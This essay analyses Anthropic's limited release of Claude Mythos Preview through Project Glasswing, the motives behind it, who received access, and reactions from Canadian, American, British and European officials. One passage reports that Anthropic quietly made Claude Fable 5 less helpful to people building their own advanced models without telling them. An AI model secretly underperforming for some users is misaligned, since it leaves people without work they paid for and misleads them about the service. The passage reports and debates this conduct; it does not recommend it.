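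The spokesperson's denial was limited to a report about 70 more companies. A developer can have enough chips to serve 120 organisations but far too few for everyone who would like to use its best model. Anthropic's wish to more than double the number of recipients within a month shows only that it was not short of chips on that small scale.

The best evidence of a wider shortage comes from Amodei himself. In the Bloomberg interview, Chang asked about reports of strained servers and customers who had used up their allowance of tokens. Amodei denied that Anthropic had bought too little computing power "by any reasonable standard", but explained that it had planned for tenfold growth in a year. Revenue had instead more than tripled in a single quarter. If that continued for a year, revenue would grow about 80-fold, since

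3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81.

Growth of ten times a year is about 1.8 times a quarter. If Anthropic's need for chips grew as fast as its revenue, it needed about 70% more computing power by the end of March than it had planned for. The estimate is rough because prices and model efficiency also change. But if it is close, Anthropic would have struggled to offer a very large new model to all its customers on 7 April.

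Amodei added that a company with enough demand can always find more computing power, although "it might just take a month or two". Anthropic found more through new agreements with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, which needed time to bring the capacity into use, and a multi-year deal with the data-centre company CoreWeave. The notes by mitchens84 also record payments of $1.25 billion a month to Elon Musk's companies SpaceX and xAI until May 2029, disclosed in a SpaceX stock-market filing. That is $15 billion a year, or nearly a third of Anthropic's annualised revenue in May.

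The shortage makes Anthropic's restraint less impressive. If the company could not have served the public before June anyway, it gave up little by withholding the model until then. The $100 million in usage credits was not a large sacrifice either. Anthropic was taking in $30 billion a year, or about $82 million a day, so the credits were worth little more than one day's revenue.

But a shortage doesn't explain why Anthropic restricted the model in the way it did. A company with too few chips can raise its prices, limit how much each customer uses or make new customers wait. Anthropic instead chose organisations that maintain important software and allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity. If it had only wanted to earn as much as possible from scarce chips, it would have let those customers use the model for anything they would pay for.

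### Was the model too expensive to sell?

Cost is a related explanation that is better documented. In the drafts that leaked in March, Anthropic called the model "very expensive for us to serve" and expected it to be very expensive for customers too. It was working to make the model "much more efficient before any general release".

So in March, Anthropic was waiting for a more efficient model as well as giving defenders a head start. In its April announcement, it named only safeguards as the condition for selling models of this class widely. These positions are compatible because both obstacles could exist at once, and Anthropic wrote in the system card that the decision was "largely" due to the model's hacking skills. But it left out the cost, a commercial consideration it had written down a few weeks earlier. That omission gives the sceptics a better argument than anything Altman said,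 and Anthropic could have weakened that argument by mentioning the cost.

How much cost mattered depends on how customers pay. Many have a monthly plan, which gives them far more use than they pay for. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that a $200 plan buys Claude tokens worth $8,000. Adding a much more expensive model to such plans could have cost Anthropic a lot of money and used up chips that other customers needed.

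When customers pay for each token, a supplier can charge enough to cover its costs. High cost is a good reason to leave the model out of monthly plans, but Anthropic could still have offered it to any company at the per-token price it had already set for Glasswing partners. Cost is therefore a poor reason to refuse a business willing to pay that price.

### Was Anthropic afraid of copying?

A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means sending the model many questions and training a cheaper model on its answers. Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, argued that this is one of the main threats to Anthropic and OpenAI. The two companies had together lost tens of billions of dollars building leading models, and developers of free models, mostly from China, copied them soon after release.

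The high price would not have prevented this. At $125 per million tokens, a billion tokens of answers, roughly the length of several thousand books, would cost $125,000, which is well within a serious developer's budget. Limiting access to about 50 known organisations gives much better protection, because Anthropic can watch what each of them does.

However, the list of partners counts against fear of copying as the main reason. It included Google, which trains competing models, and Microsoft, which has an obvious interest in depending less on other companies' models. Anthropic could rely on contracts and monitoring, but a company worried mainly about its secrets would have been unlikely to include these two among the first to get access.

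Anthropic took precautions against copying when it sold a related model, Claude Fable 5, to the public in June. The model had safeguards against distillation, as well as safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Anthropic also made it less helpful to people developing their own advanced language models, at first without telling them. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After criticism, Anthropic began openly passing such requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

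Anthropic justified the hidden limits on safety grounds, saying it did not want to speed up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. It also pointed out that its terms of service already forbade customers from using Claude to develop competing models. The limits served a safety aim and protected the business, but Anthropic presented them mainly as a safety measure. This makes it more plausible that commercial reasons played some part in April too, although it doesn't show which ones.

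### What can the June release tell us?

Anthropic's later conduct is a better test of these explanations than guesses about its motives, because each explanation implies something about when and how the company would sell a similar model.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
| Danger of attacks | Public sale only with limits on hacking, and a less restricted model for trusted partners | Both, with Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for partners |
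| Marketing | A dramatic warning, then public sale while people are still interested | It began public sales after two months |
| Too little computing power | Public sale once more chips are available, with no special treatment of hacking | It signed deals for more capacity and began public sales, but still limited hacking |
| High cost | A more efficient model before public sale | Its prices cannot settle this, because they depend on demand as well as cost |
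| Fear of copying | Protection against copying in the public model | It added safeguards against distillation |

The two-month delay does little to show which explanation is right. It is long enough to build safeguards, but it also matches Amodei's estimate of how long it takes to find more computing power, and Anthropic might have chosen the same delay for marketing reasons.

Anthropic's handling of hacking requests is more useful evidence. A request for help with an exploit needs about as much computing power as any other programming request of the same length, so neither a chip shortage nor high costs would give a company a reason to single it out. Anthropic blocked such requests from the public and kept a less restricted model for selected partners, although some of the people it turned away would have paid. It had said in April that it would do this.

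Even this could be marketing, if Anthropic kept the restrictions to protect its reputation for caution. But a company that keeps costly restrictions for that reason is doing what it would do if it believed in the danger. The two motives would lead to different behavior only when the restrictions became too expensive to keep.

Shortly after Anthropic released the public model, Fable 5, Amazon head Andy Jassy told White House officials that researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. The government then barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched off both models for all customers to comply. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had little to gain from a false alarm.

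Anthropic now argued that the danger was small. It said the demonstration had revealed only a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any such trick. Sceptics had said much the same about Mythos Preview in April. The two cases differ, because one successful trick against Fable 5 is weak evidence of what an unrestricted model can do. But Anthropic stressed the danger when explaining a restriction and played it down when it wanted to keep selling, which is a good reason to rely on outside tests.

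Fear is also a risky way to sell a product, because a government persuaded that a company's models are dangerous may restrict them. In April the White House was resisting Anthropic's plan to add customers, and in June it issued an order that left the company's two newest models without customers, at least for a time.

Thompson sympathised with people who saw Anthropic's warnings as "scare-mongering for the sake of marketing", but thought the cautious rollout of Mythos was justified. He believed that Anthropic's leaders were sincere, and that their sincerity made the company commercially strong because its safety policies so often turned out to be good for business. He compared the company to Apple, which has always presented its self-interested decisions as good for users, and has often been right.

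If Thompson is correct, we can rarely tell whether Anthropic acted from principle or self-interest, because both lead to the same decision. Cases where the two conflict are more revealing. Amodei offered one when he told Chang that Anthropic had cut off access to its models in China at a cost of several hundred million dollars, then a significant part of its revenue. But that decision may also have served Anthropic's interests, because the developers most likely to copy its models were in China.

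## Who received access, and was the choice elitist?

Anthropic had to choose who would receive Claude Mythos Preview first. Critics called the choice elitist for different reasons. Some objected that it gave the richest companies an advantage, and others that the programme left out independent researchers and small suppliers. Critics also complained that the list was American and that a private company had drawn it up alone.

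### The partners and their terms

Anthropic named eleven other organisations as launch partners. Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft make operating systems, browsers and cloud services that billions of people use. Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia make chips and network equipment, while CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell computer security. The other two were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software.

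Anthropic did not name the 40 or more other organisations in its announcement. It said only that they build or maintain critical software infrastructure and could use the model on their own code and on open-source code. The first 50 or so recipients also included government agencies such as the NSA, according to The Decoder. The NSA was an unusual member of a defensive programme because it breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones.

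The only criterion Anthropic gave in April was the importance of an organisation's software, and it offered companies no way to apply. Many sought access anyway, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying for it.

Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer told Dario Amodei in a letter published in *RELEASE* (2026) that a non-disclosure agreement was stopping the partners from warning anyone else about the flaws they found. He wanted a large hospital with access, for example, to be able to warn smaller hospitals that ran similar software.

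Anthropic disputed part of this. A spokesperson quoted by Babu (2026), in *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*, said Glasswing had never had a specific non-disclosure agreement. The partners had asked for confidentiality because they worried about sharing sensitive findings and becoming targets for attackers. In mid-May, about five weeks after the launch, Anthropic began telling them they could share findings, tools and code with other companies, regulators, open-source maintainers and the press, as long as they followed the usual rules for disclosing flaws responsibly.

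Gottheimer took credit for the change, while Anthropic said it had adapted the terms as the programme matured. The original terms made it harder for organisations outside the programme to benefit from it during those five weeks.

### Help for open-source maintainers

Volunteers and small teams maintain much of the open-source code that large companies depend on. Anthropic gave $2.5 million to two open-source security projects, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, through the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Maintainers who wanted to use the model could apply through a separate programme, Claude for Open Source.

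The $4 million in donations is much less than the $100 million in usage credits, but cash can pay people to check reports and write patches, which was the slowest part of the work. If a year of a skilled maintainer's time costs $200,000, the donations would pay for 20 years of work, or about one week for each of the more than 1,000 open-source projects Anthropic scanned with the model. A week might be enough for a project with one serious flaw, but it is far too little if there are dozens.

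Anthropic added more support on 21 August, when *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. The fund consists of credits for using Claude, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). The credits can pay for a model to draft patches, but volunteers still have to find time to review them.

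### Did the richest companies gain an advantage?

The day after the announcement, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen joked that the most advanced AI now cost minus $9 million for eleven companies and an infinite amount for everyone else. *AGI Is Here. Do You Have a Ticket?*, by the software developer Ruohang Feng, explains that $100 million in credits divided among eleven outside partners is about $9 million each.

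That figure is too high, because the 40 or more other organisations shared the credits. The most Anthropic promised comes to $2 million each when divided among 50 recipients, which is trivial for a company like Apple or Google. Access was worth more than the credits, since nobody else could buy it.

Feng's central criticism was that independent developers could not buy access to Mythos Preview at any price, whereas someone who can't afford a Ferrari could in principle earn the money for one. Feng compared Anthropic to a blacksmith who decides that a new sword is too sharp for the public and gives it only to the king and his knights. The king becomes stronger even if the blacksmith is sincere. Feng expected the partners to have secured their systems and built a lasting lead by the time everyone else received a similar model.

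But he did not want Anthropic to release the model to everyone, because criminals could use it against hospitals and power grids. He objected to the size of the group and the power it gained.

The advantage was probably greatest for companies that sell security. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks could use the model while many of their competitors could not, and customers might prefer a supplier with access. Nobody has published figures on how much business the partners gained this way.

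Early members also had more reliable access, which for a time made membership matter even more than it had in April. When a US government order in June led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, some Glasswing members kept Mythos Preview, according to OODA Loop's *Early Users of Anthropic Mythos Still Have Access After US Order*. Cisco confirmed that it still had access.

Mehmet Yilmaz, who writes as cablepull (2026), criticised Anthropic more harshly in *Open Letter* on 10 April. He claimed to speak for many colleagues in computer security but was the only signatory. He called Project Glasswing "pay to play" and argued that if the model was so dangerous, universities and standards bodies should have examined the threat before large companies got to use it. He also quoted Anthropic's constitution for Claude, under which the model should view contributing to dangerous concentrations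 of power as a serious harm.

Anthropic gave the partners credits and chose them for the software they maintain, so "pay to play" is the wrong description. Yilmaz also wrote as if Anthropic had announced a threat to human existence, which it had not. The British AI Security Institute, an outside body, had received a version of the model before the announcement and was already testing it.

The letter was more persuasive on the narrower point that a respectable list of customers does not prove that anyone can control the model. "Who gets it is not a safety mechanism," Yilmaz wrote. Anthropic did not block partners' flagged requests, so it relied heavily on their good conduct and security.

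### Researchers and small suppliers

Schneier and David Lie thought it sensible to start with the largest software makers, who could patch the most widely used code first. They were more worried about software those companies do not make, such as industrial control systems, medical devices and regional banking systems.

Schneier and Lie wanted access for academic researchers and for specialists in areas such as medical devices and control systems. They reasoned that a model does best with code that resembles its training data, which includes a great deal of Linux and very little software for heart monitors. Mythos Preview would probably do worse on heart monitors on its own, but an attacker who understood them could supply the missing knowledge. Defenders need the same combination of model and expertise, and 50 organisations cannot supply expertise in every field.

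A reader of their essay doubted that finding flaws in this kind of software requires such a powerful model, because the software is usually so insecure. If so, specialists could have made a good start with the public models that AISLE and others were using. But the specialists would still have lacked Mythos Preview's ability to prove a flaw's importance by exploiting it, which can help persuade a reluctant manufacturer to act.

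Scorah and Petras (2026), in *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos*, objected that Anthropic had brought in no labour union and no group that tries to hold AI companies to account. They are co-founders of Back Channel, an alliance of such groups. They acknowledged that a cybersecurity problem might call for a cybersecurity response, but argued that attacks on this scale also affect workers and elections.

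A union has little code to scan, so giving it the model would have prevented few attacks. But the union could still have had a say in which hospitals or utilities got access first. Scorah and Petras are therefore more convincing about who should decide on access than about who should get it.

### An American list

All eleven launch partners are headquartered in the United States. In an interview with Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation*, the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Yoshua Bengio asked about "all the companies and all the countries that didn't get access". Ten days after the announcement, regulators and executives in Europe still said they could not use the model or fully understand what it had found.

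One innocent explanation for the mostly American list is that American companies make most of the world's operating systems, browsers and cloud services. A list based only on how many people use a company's software would also be mostly American. This does not explain why JPMorganChase was a launch partner when no foreign bank was. A bank's internal software matters mainly to that bank and its customers, and other countries have banks whose failure would be just as serious for those countries.

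Anthropic also presented the project partly as a matter of American security. It wrote in the announcement that the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead in AI technology", and it offered to work with local, state and federal officials. A foreign government could reasonably conclude that its own systems were not the first priority.

### Who should decide?

Bengio's broader objection was that "private individuals are deciding the fate of infrastructure for everyone else". Schneier and Lie agreed. They took Anthropic's restraint as evidence of seriousness and did not accuse it of bad faith. But they argued that the company was choosing which infrastructure to defend first and would inevitably miss something. If it missed the software that runs a hospital, the patients would suffer from a decision in which they had no say.

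Companies choose their customers all the time, and usually nobody minds, because a rejected customer can go elsewhere. Those denied access to Mythos Preview could not get the same ability elsewhere, at least for some months. Anthropic's choice also affected third parties, as a decision about who receives a scarce vaccine does.

Even a modest rule, such as giving credible defenders access first, would raise political questions. An American company might count the firms that run the services its customers use as credible defenders, while people in a smaller country might think of their national cybersecurity agency. If Anthropic gave the model to one government, it would have to decide whether to give it to that government's rivals, or to an ally that was becoming less democratic. Anthropic's engineers have no special skill in answering such questions, and voters cannot remove them if they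 answer badly.

In Anthropic's defence, no public body had the job of deciding who could use such a model in April. Selling it to everyone or keeping it from everyone would also have been a private company's decision that affected the public. The complaint is therefore stronger as a case for creating a new institution than as a criticism of what Anthropic did that week.

### Who benefits from a partner's patch?

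The main reply to the charge of elitism is that people outside the partner organizations benefited too. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes the partners as responsible for "the infrastructure billions of people depend on". If Google fixes a flaw in its browser, a student in Nairobi is as safe from that flaw as a Google executive, once both have the update.

Firefox users benefited from Mythos Preview without needing access to it. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the model, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing*. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large number of websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Fixing those bugs also protects the people who use those websites.

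But how much a patch helps depends on what software someone uses and who updates it.

| Who is at risk | Does a partner's patch help them? |
|---|---|
| Customers of a partner's cloud service | Yes, once the partner installs it on its own computers |
| People whose browser or phone updates itself | Yes, usually within days |
| Owners of devices that contain the same open-source code | Only if the manufacturer issues an update and someone installs it |
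| Organisations that postpone updates | Not until they install it, and meanwhile attackers can study the patch to find the flaw |
| Organisations with custom or specialist software | Only if their software contains the same code |

The reply works well for ordinary consumers, who mostly use recent products from large companies, but badly for a rural hospital with old equipment and no one to maintain it.

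Anthropic's own scan of open-source software helped more outsiders than the partners' work on their private systems did. Reviewers had confirmed roughly 1,100 serious flaws in that software, which Anthropic counted separately from its partners' findings. Maintainers could receive reports without access to the model, although the reports also gave them more work.

The patches therefore address much of the complaint about security, but not the one about commercial advantage, because fixing Windows doesn't help a small security company compete with CrowdStrike.

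### Would a longer list have been too risky?

Anthropic could also reply that each additional user makes the model more likely to reach an attacker. AFP's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) reported that the White House resisted the 70 proposed additions partly on security grounds, and the Discord group had already shown that outsiders could get access. A reader of Schneier and Lie's essay raised the same worry, asking what would happen when professors shared the model with their graduate students.

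The size of the risk depends on how careful the users are as well as how many there are. If each organisation has the same independent chance p of letting an outsider in over some period, then for n organisations

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each organisation independently had a 1% chance of a leak, an invented figure, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39% for 50 organisations, 70% for 120 and 87% for 200. If better security cut each organisation's chance to 0.1%, the chance for 200 organisations would be about 18%, less than half that for 50 organisations at 1%. The risk of leaks is therefore a good reason to demand strong security from every member, but a weaker reason to keep out a small university laboratory that can meet the same standard. Anthropic could also end a leak of this kind by closing the account.

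Critics would probably have complained about a shorter list too, since choosing only five companies would have strengthened the charge that Anthropic favoured the powerful. A list of 500 would still have left out nearly everyone. These points are a fair answer to people who object to any exclusive list, but not to those who object to how Anthropic chose the names. Anthropic could have kept the list at 50, published its criteria and reserved a few places for researchers and small maintainers.

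### The extension of 2 June

Eight weeks after the launch, Anthropic announced that about 150 more organisations would join, bringing the total to roughly 200. The newcomers were based in more than 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and many worked in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model.

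Anthropic again did not publish the names. CyberScoop's sources identified two of the newcomers as Netskope and Rubrik, which sell cloud security and data management. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

The extension addressed the complaint about nationality more than any other, because the programme now had members in many more jurisdictions, and perhaps on several continents. It also brought in some of the industries that Schneier and Lie had worried about. Anthropic said that the new members were based in about 15 countries and that most of them provided critical infrastructure to many more.

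Small organisations benefited much less. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That is a clearer test than the one it gave in April, and a sensible way to protect as many people as possible with a limited number of places. But if Anthropic applied it strictly, few small organisations would qualify. Even a system that served all of Canada's roughly 40 million people would fall well short. A community bank or a rural hospital could benefit only through a large supplier.

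Independent researchers and open-source maintainers also had to wait. Anthropic named maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers among its priorities for further expansion. It wrote that "hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers, and maintainers" would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities and tools. Even if the total is only 200,000, the programme had reached about one in a thousand of them.

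The extension largely failed to address the complaint about private power. Anthropic said it had worked closely with the American government, its partners and open-source maintainers, but it still announced the result itself. It did not publish the full list of recipients or give rejected organisations a way to appeal.

### Proposals for a fairer procedure

In April, Anthropic had suggested an independent body, which could address the complaint about private power. But Anthropic did not say whether the body would choose who receives a model or only coordinate repairs after Anthropic had chosen the recipients.

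Schneier and Lie wanted internationally coordinated rules for independent audits, mandatory publication of overall performance figures, and funding so that academic and civil-society researchers could use such models. At $125 per million output tokens, many university groups could make little use of access without funding. Bengio proposed a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether new medicines can be sold. He wanted it to consider harm in other countries too, and thought any serious international response would need an agreement with China.

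When only some organisations can have access to the model, deciding who gets it first requires a rule for comparing candidates. An audit could show whether the model is dangerous, and a regulator could decide whether to allow its sale, but neither would necessarily settle who comes first. One reasonable rule would be to compare how many people each candidate would protect whom existing members do not. A fifth company scanning the Linux kernel might add little, because the other four may already have found most of the same flaws. The first water supplier might add a great deal, even with far fewer customers.

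The American government adopted parts of this approach on the day of the June extension. In an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the White House told officials to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches, which could reduce duplicated work. It also told them to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. Anthropic's test of 100 million people tends to exclude these organisations.

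Under the same order, developers can voluntarily let the government examine a powerful model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it, and the government can help choose those partners. This gives elected officials some influence over the list, but it does not make the process public, and in August the administration decided not to publish the finished framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear who the trusted partners would be and whether any foreign governments would qualify.

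*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) described fears that a few dominant companies were shaping the rules in private. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted a civilian agency to oversee advanced AI so that people could see and question its decisions. The legal and policy site Just Security warned that the government and a developer could keep a model within a privileged circle indefinitely. In one respect this was a step backwards, since Anthropic had at least named its launch partners.

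On 6 October, Anthropic made its procedure more open by expanding its Cyber Verification Program into three levels of access, and security teams could apply for the level that suited their work. Existing Glasswing members moved to a level called Specialized Access. Feng had asked in April whether "temporary" would mean six months, a year or two years. It turned out to be about six months for security professionals who qualified, though Anthropic still decided who qualified.

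## Why did Canada's AI minister praise the decision, and how did other governments react?

Evan Solomon, Canada's minister of artificial intelligence, praised Anthropic on 14 April 2026 for letting defenders use Claude Mythos Preview before anyone else. Other governments sounded more alarmed. American and British officials warned banks about the model, and European officials spent weeks asking for access to it. As far as anyone reported, only American and British officials had tested it by the end of May.

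### What did Solomon praise?

Before Solomon spoke, the Bank of Canada, the finance department and the major banks had discussed the model on Friday 10 April, in a group that prepares the financial sector for emergencies. On Monday, Solomon told reporters he would meet Anthropic's senior leadership the next day, as Karadeglija reported in *AI Minister to meet with Anthropic on cyber risks posed by Mythos* (2026).

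In a statement his office sent out after the meeting, Solomon called working with defenders first, instead of releasing the model broadly, "the responsible path". He said it "gives people protecting critical systems a head start" (Global News, *Canada’s AI minister says Anthropic withholding Mythos is ‘responsible’*, 2026).

Solomon praised the order in which people got access. He did not say that the model was as capable as Anthropic claimed, or that Anthropic had picked the right defenders. His position doesn't require much faith in the company's claims. Someone who thought the model had only a one-in-five chance of being dangerous could still want the makers of important software to try it first, because a delay of a few months would do most people little harm.

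The same day, Solomon told the Canadian news site The Logic that he had left the meeting "feeling confident that we have robust safety measures here in government", and that he had been just as confident beforehand. According to *Canada can withstand cybersecurity risks posed by Mythos, Solomon says* (Osman and Hemmadi, 2026), he based this confidence on the abilities of the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. He would not say whether he had asked for access to the model, which no Canadian department or company had at the time.

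Solomon's two statements are compatible if he was confident about the federal government's own computers but worried about everyone else's. Otherwise they are hard to reconcile, because Canada's defenders would hardly need a head start if its systems could already withstand the model. There was good reason to worry about systems outside the federal government, since the Centre for Cyber Security had reported in January that Canadian organisations of every size were vulnerable to ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

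At the meeting, Anthropic's executives also told Solomon when they would report a user to the authorities. The Canadian government had called in AI companies after learning that OpenAI did not immediately report messages between ChatGPT and the person who carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Anthropic may have compared well with OpenAI on reporting users, which may partly explain Solomon's warm tone, though he never made the comparison.

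Raquel Dancho, a Conservative MP and her party's industry spokesperson, responded on 15 April. She was glad that Solomon appeared to take the threat seriously, but said Canada lacked up-to-date laws and frameworks for the risks of models like Mythos. *Canada is vulnerable to Anthropic's Mythos, says Conservative industry critic* (Osman, 2026) reported that she called the Liberals' earlier attempt to regulate AI a "disaster". That attempt had never passed Parliament, and a cybersecurity bill was still in the Senate.

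Another minister soon conceded much of her point. On 21 April a senator asked Public Safety Minister Gary Anandasangaree whether he had talked to Anthropic about bringing Canada into Project Glasswing. According to the Senate of Canada's *Question Period* (2026), he replied that he was "not directly involved with it right now". On what laws Canada needed and how to protect people from new technologies, he said, "I can't say we have the answers right now".

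### Canada joins Project Glasswing

Canada got access seven weeks after Solomon's meeting. On 2 June, the day Anthropic extended the programme, he confirmed that the government had joined through the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. Global News' *Canada has access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI model, minister says* (2026) reported that he could not say which companies had access. In *Anthropic gives Canada's national cybersecurity agency access to Mythos model* (Reevely and Osman, 2026), he called the centre's access a "very important step".

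BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model* pointed out that the new arrangement left Canada dependent on an American company's willingness to share. It quoted Jon Ferguson of the Canadian Internet Registration Authority, which manages the .ca domain. Ferguson thought Mythos might be less a technological revolution than clever marketing, but that it still showed how vulnerable Canada was without its own AI capacity. His argument holds even if Anthropic exaggerated the danger, because another company could one day withhold a model that Canada needs.

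Prime Minister Mark Carney launched a national AI strategy on 4 June, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). Within ten days, the US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had given him a new example of the dependence that worried Ferguson by cutting off all customers, including Canadians.

"Nobody has done anything wrong in the situation," Carney said in Ireland on 14 June, before a G7 summit. But he thought Canada would be wrong not to learn from the episode and find more suppliers. "It is never a good idea to have one option," he said (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). Solomon had judged in April whether Anthropic was behaving responsibly, but Carney worried that Canada could lose access to a model however responsibly its developer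 behaved.

### Warnings to banks in Washington and London

On 7 April, the day of the announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the head of the Federal Reserve, called bank chiefs to the Treasury at short notice. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were protecting their systems. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), the guests included the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs.

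Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan could not attend. His bank was the only one with access at first, Reuters reported in *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says* (The Star, 2026). Bessent and Powell were therefore warning the other banks about a model those banks could not test.

The Treasury and the Federal Reserve did not comment, but Kevin Hassett, the White House's chief economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television. He said Bessent and Powell "went through the cyber risks", according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). Hassett also said Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out".

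Anthropic presented the decision as its own, and the draft that leaked in March supports that. But the company had talked to American officials about the model before the launch, so the officials may have encouraged a decision that Anthropic was going to make anyway. Neither side published an agreement.

President Trump had ordered the US government to stop using Anthropic's products after the dispute over military use, but by mid-April the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was testing the model's hacking ability, according to a Politico story summarised in Reuters' *Federal agencies skirt Trump’s Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model* (2026). On 17 April, the White House called a meeting with Dario Amodei "productive and constructive". By then the administration was seeking wider access for itself, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss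 Mythos Access* (2026) reported.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps American power plants and banks protect themselves, still had no access to the model on 21 April, although other agencies were using it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Solomon had praised Anthropic for putting "people protecting critical systems" first, and the agency's job is to help those people.

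British regulators responded within days. On 12 April, the Financial Times reported urgent talks between the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority, the Treasury and the National Cyber Security Centre. The Standard's *UK financial regulators rush to assess risks of Anthropic latest AI model* said banks, insurers and exchanges expected a briefing within two weeks. The talks took place in a standing group whose members include eight of the country's biggest banks, according to Computing's *UK regulators set sights on Anthropic’s Mythos*. The MP Danny Kruger also wrote to the government about the model.

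On 15 April, technology secretary Liz Kendall and security minister Dan Jarvis published an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They relied on tests by the government's AI Security Institute, which had found the model "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any it had previously assessed. They added that the abilities of leading models were now doubling every four months instead of every eight. At that rate, abilities would grow eightfold in a year, compared with almost threefold before.

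The ministers followed their warning with much less dramatic advice, asking companies to discuss cyber risk at board level, sign up for free alerts and get certified under an existing government scheme that covers basics such as updates, passwords and backups. Kendall and Jarvis wrote that most successful attacks exploit simple weaknesses, and used this point to tell businesses what to fix first. The penetration tester who spoke to the Guardian had made the same point to play down the model's importance.

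A week later, the communications regulator, Ofcom, cited the same evaluation in *Letter to operators of an essential service on cyber security implications* but described the model as "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities. Both descriptions are defensible, since the model had a clear but not enormous lead in the institute's simulated attack. Critics and supporters of Anthropic were arguing over the same two descriptions, and British officials evidently hadn't agreed on one either.

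### Europe asks for access

The head of Germany's cybersecurity agency, Claudia Plattner, expected the model to significantly affect the threat from hackers. Her staff had not been able to test it but had learned how it worked by talking to its developers, the news agency dpa reported on 11 April in *Germany’s cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US* (2026). European Central Bank supervisors were also gathering information so they could question banks about their defences, according to Insurance Journal's *ECB to Quiz Bankers About Risks of Anthropic’s New AI Model* (2026).

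European officials soon began asking for access to the model. Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, said on 21 April that all relevant institutions should have access "to avoid competitive distortions". Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026) shows he was worried about fairness between companies as well as security. Eight days later his colleague Michael Theurer urged the European Commission and national governments to officially ask Anthropic, "or rather the United States", for access. He evidently thought Washington would have a say in the decision.

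The Commission had talked to Anthropic by then but had no access to Mythos. In early May, Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because of the short notice. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* describes how OpenAI took advantage of the Commission's lack of access. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who now worked for OpenAI, wrote to the Commission to offer access to a new OpenAI model with similar skills.

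At a parliamentary hearing on 6 May, European officials were fairly calm. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, said companies were successfully patching their software with less sophisticated models already on the market. He expected a painful few years but not "security's doomsday". Despina Spanou of the Commission wanted people to stop treating the issue as "all about Mythos", because other models would bring the same problems. She urged countries to apply the cybersecurity rules they already had.

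Commission officials planned to travel to San Francisco on 28 May to ask again for access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Within days Anthropic agreed to let ENISA into Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Some press reports then counted the agency as a member. But on 1 July the Commission confirmed that, following the American restrictions, the offer had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

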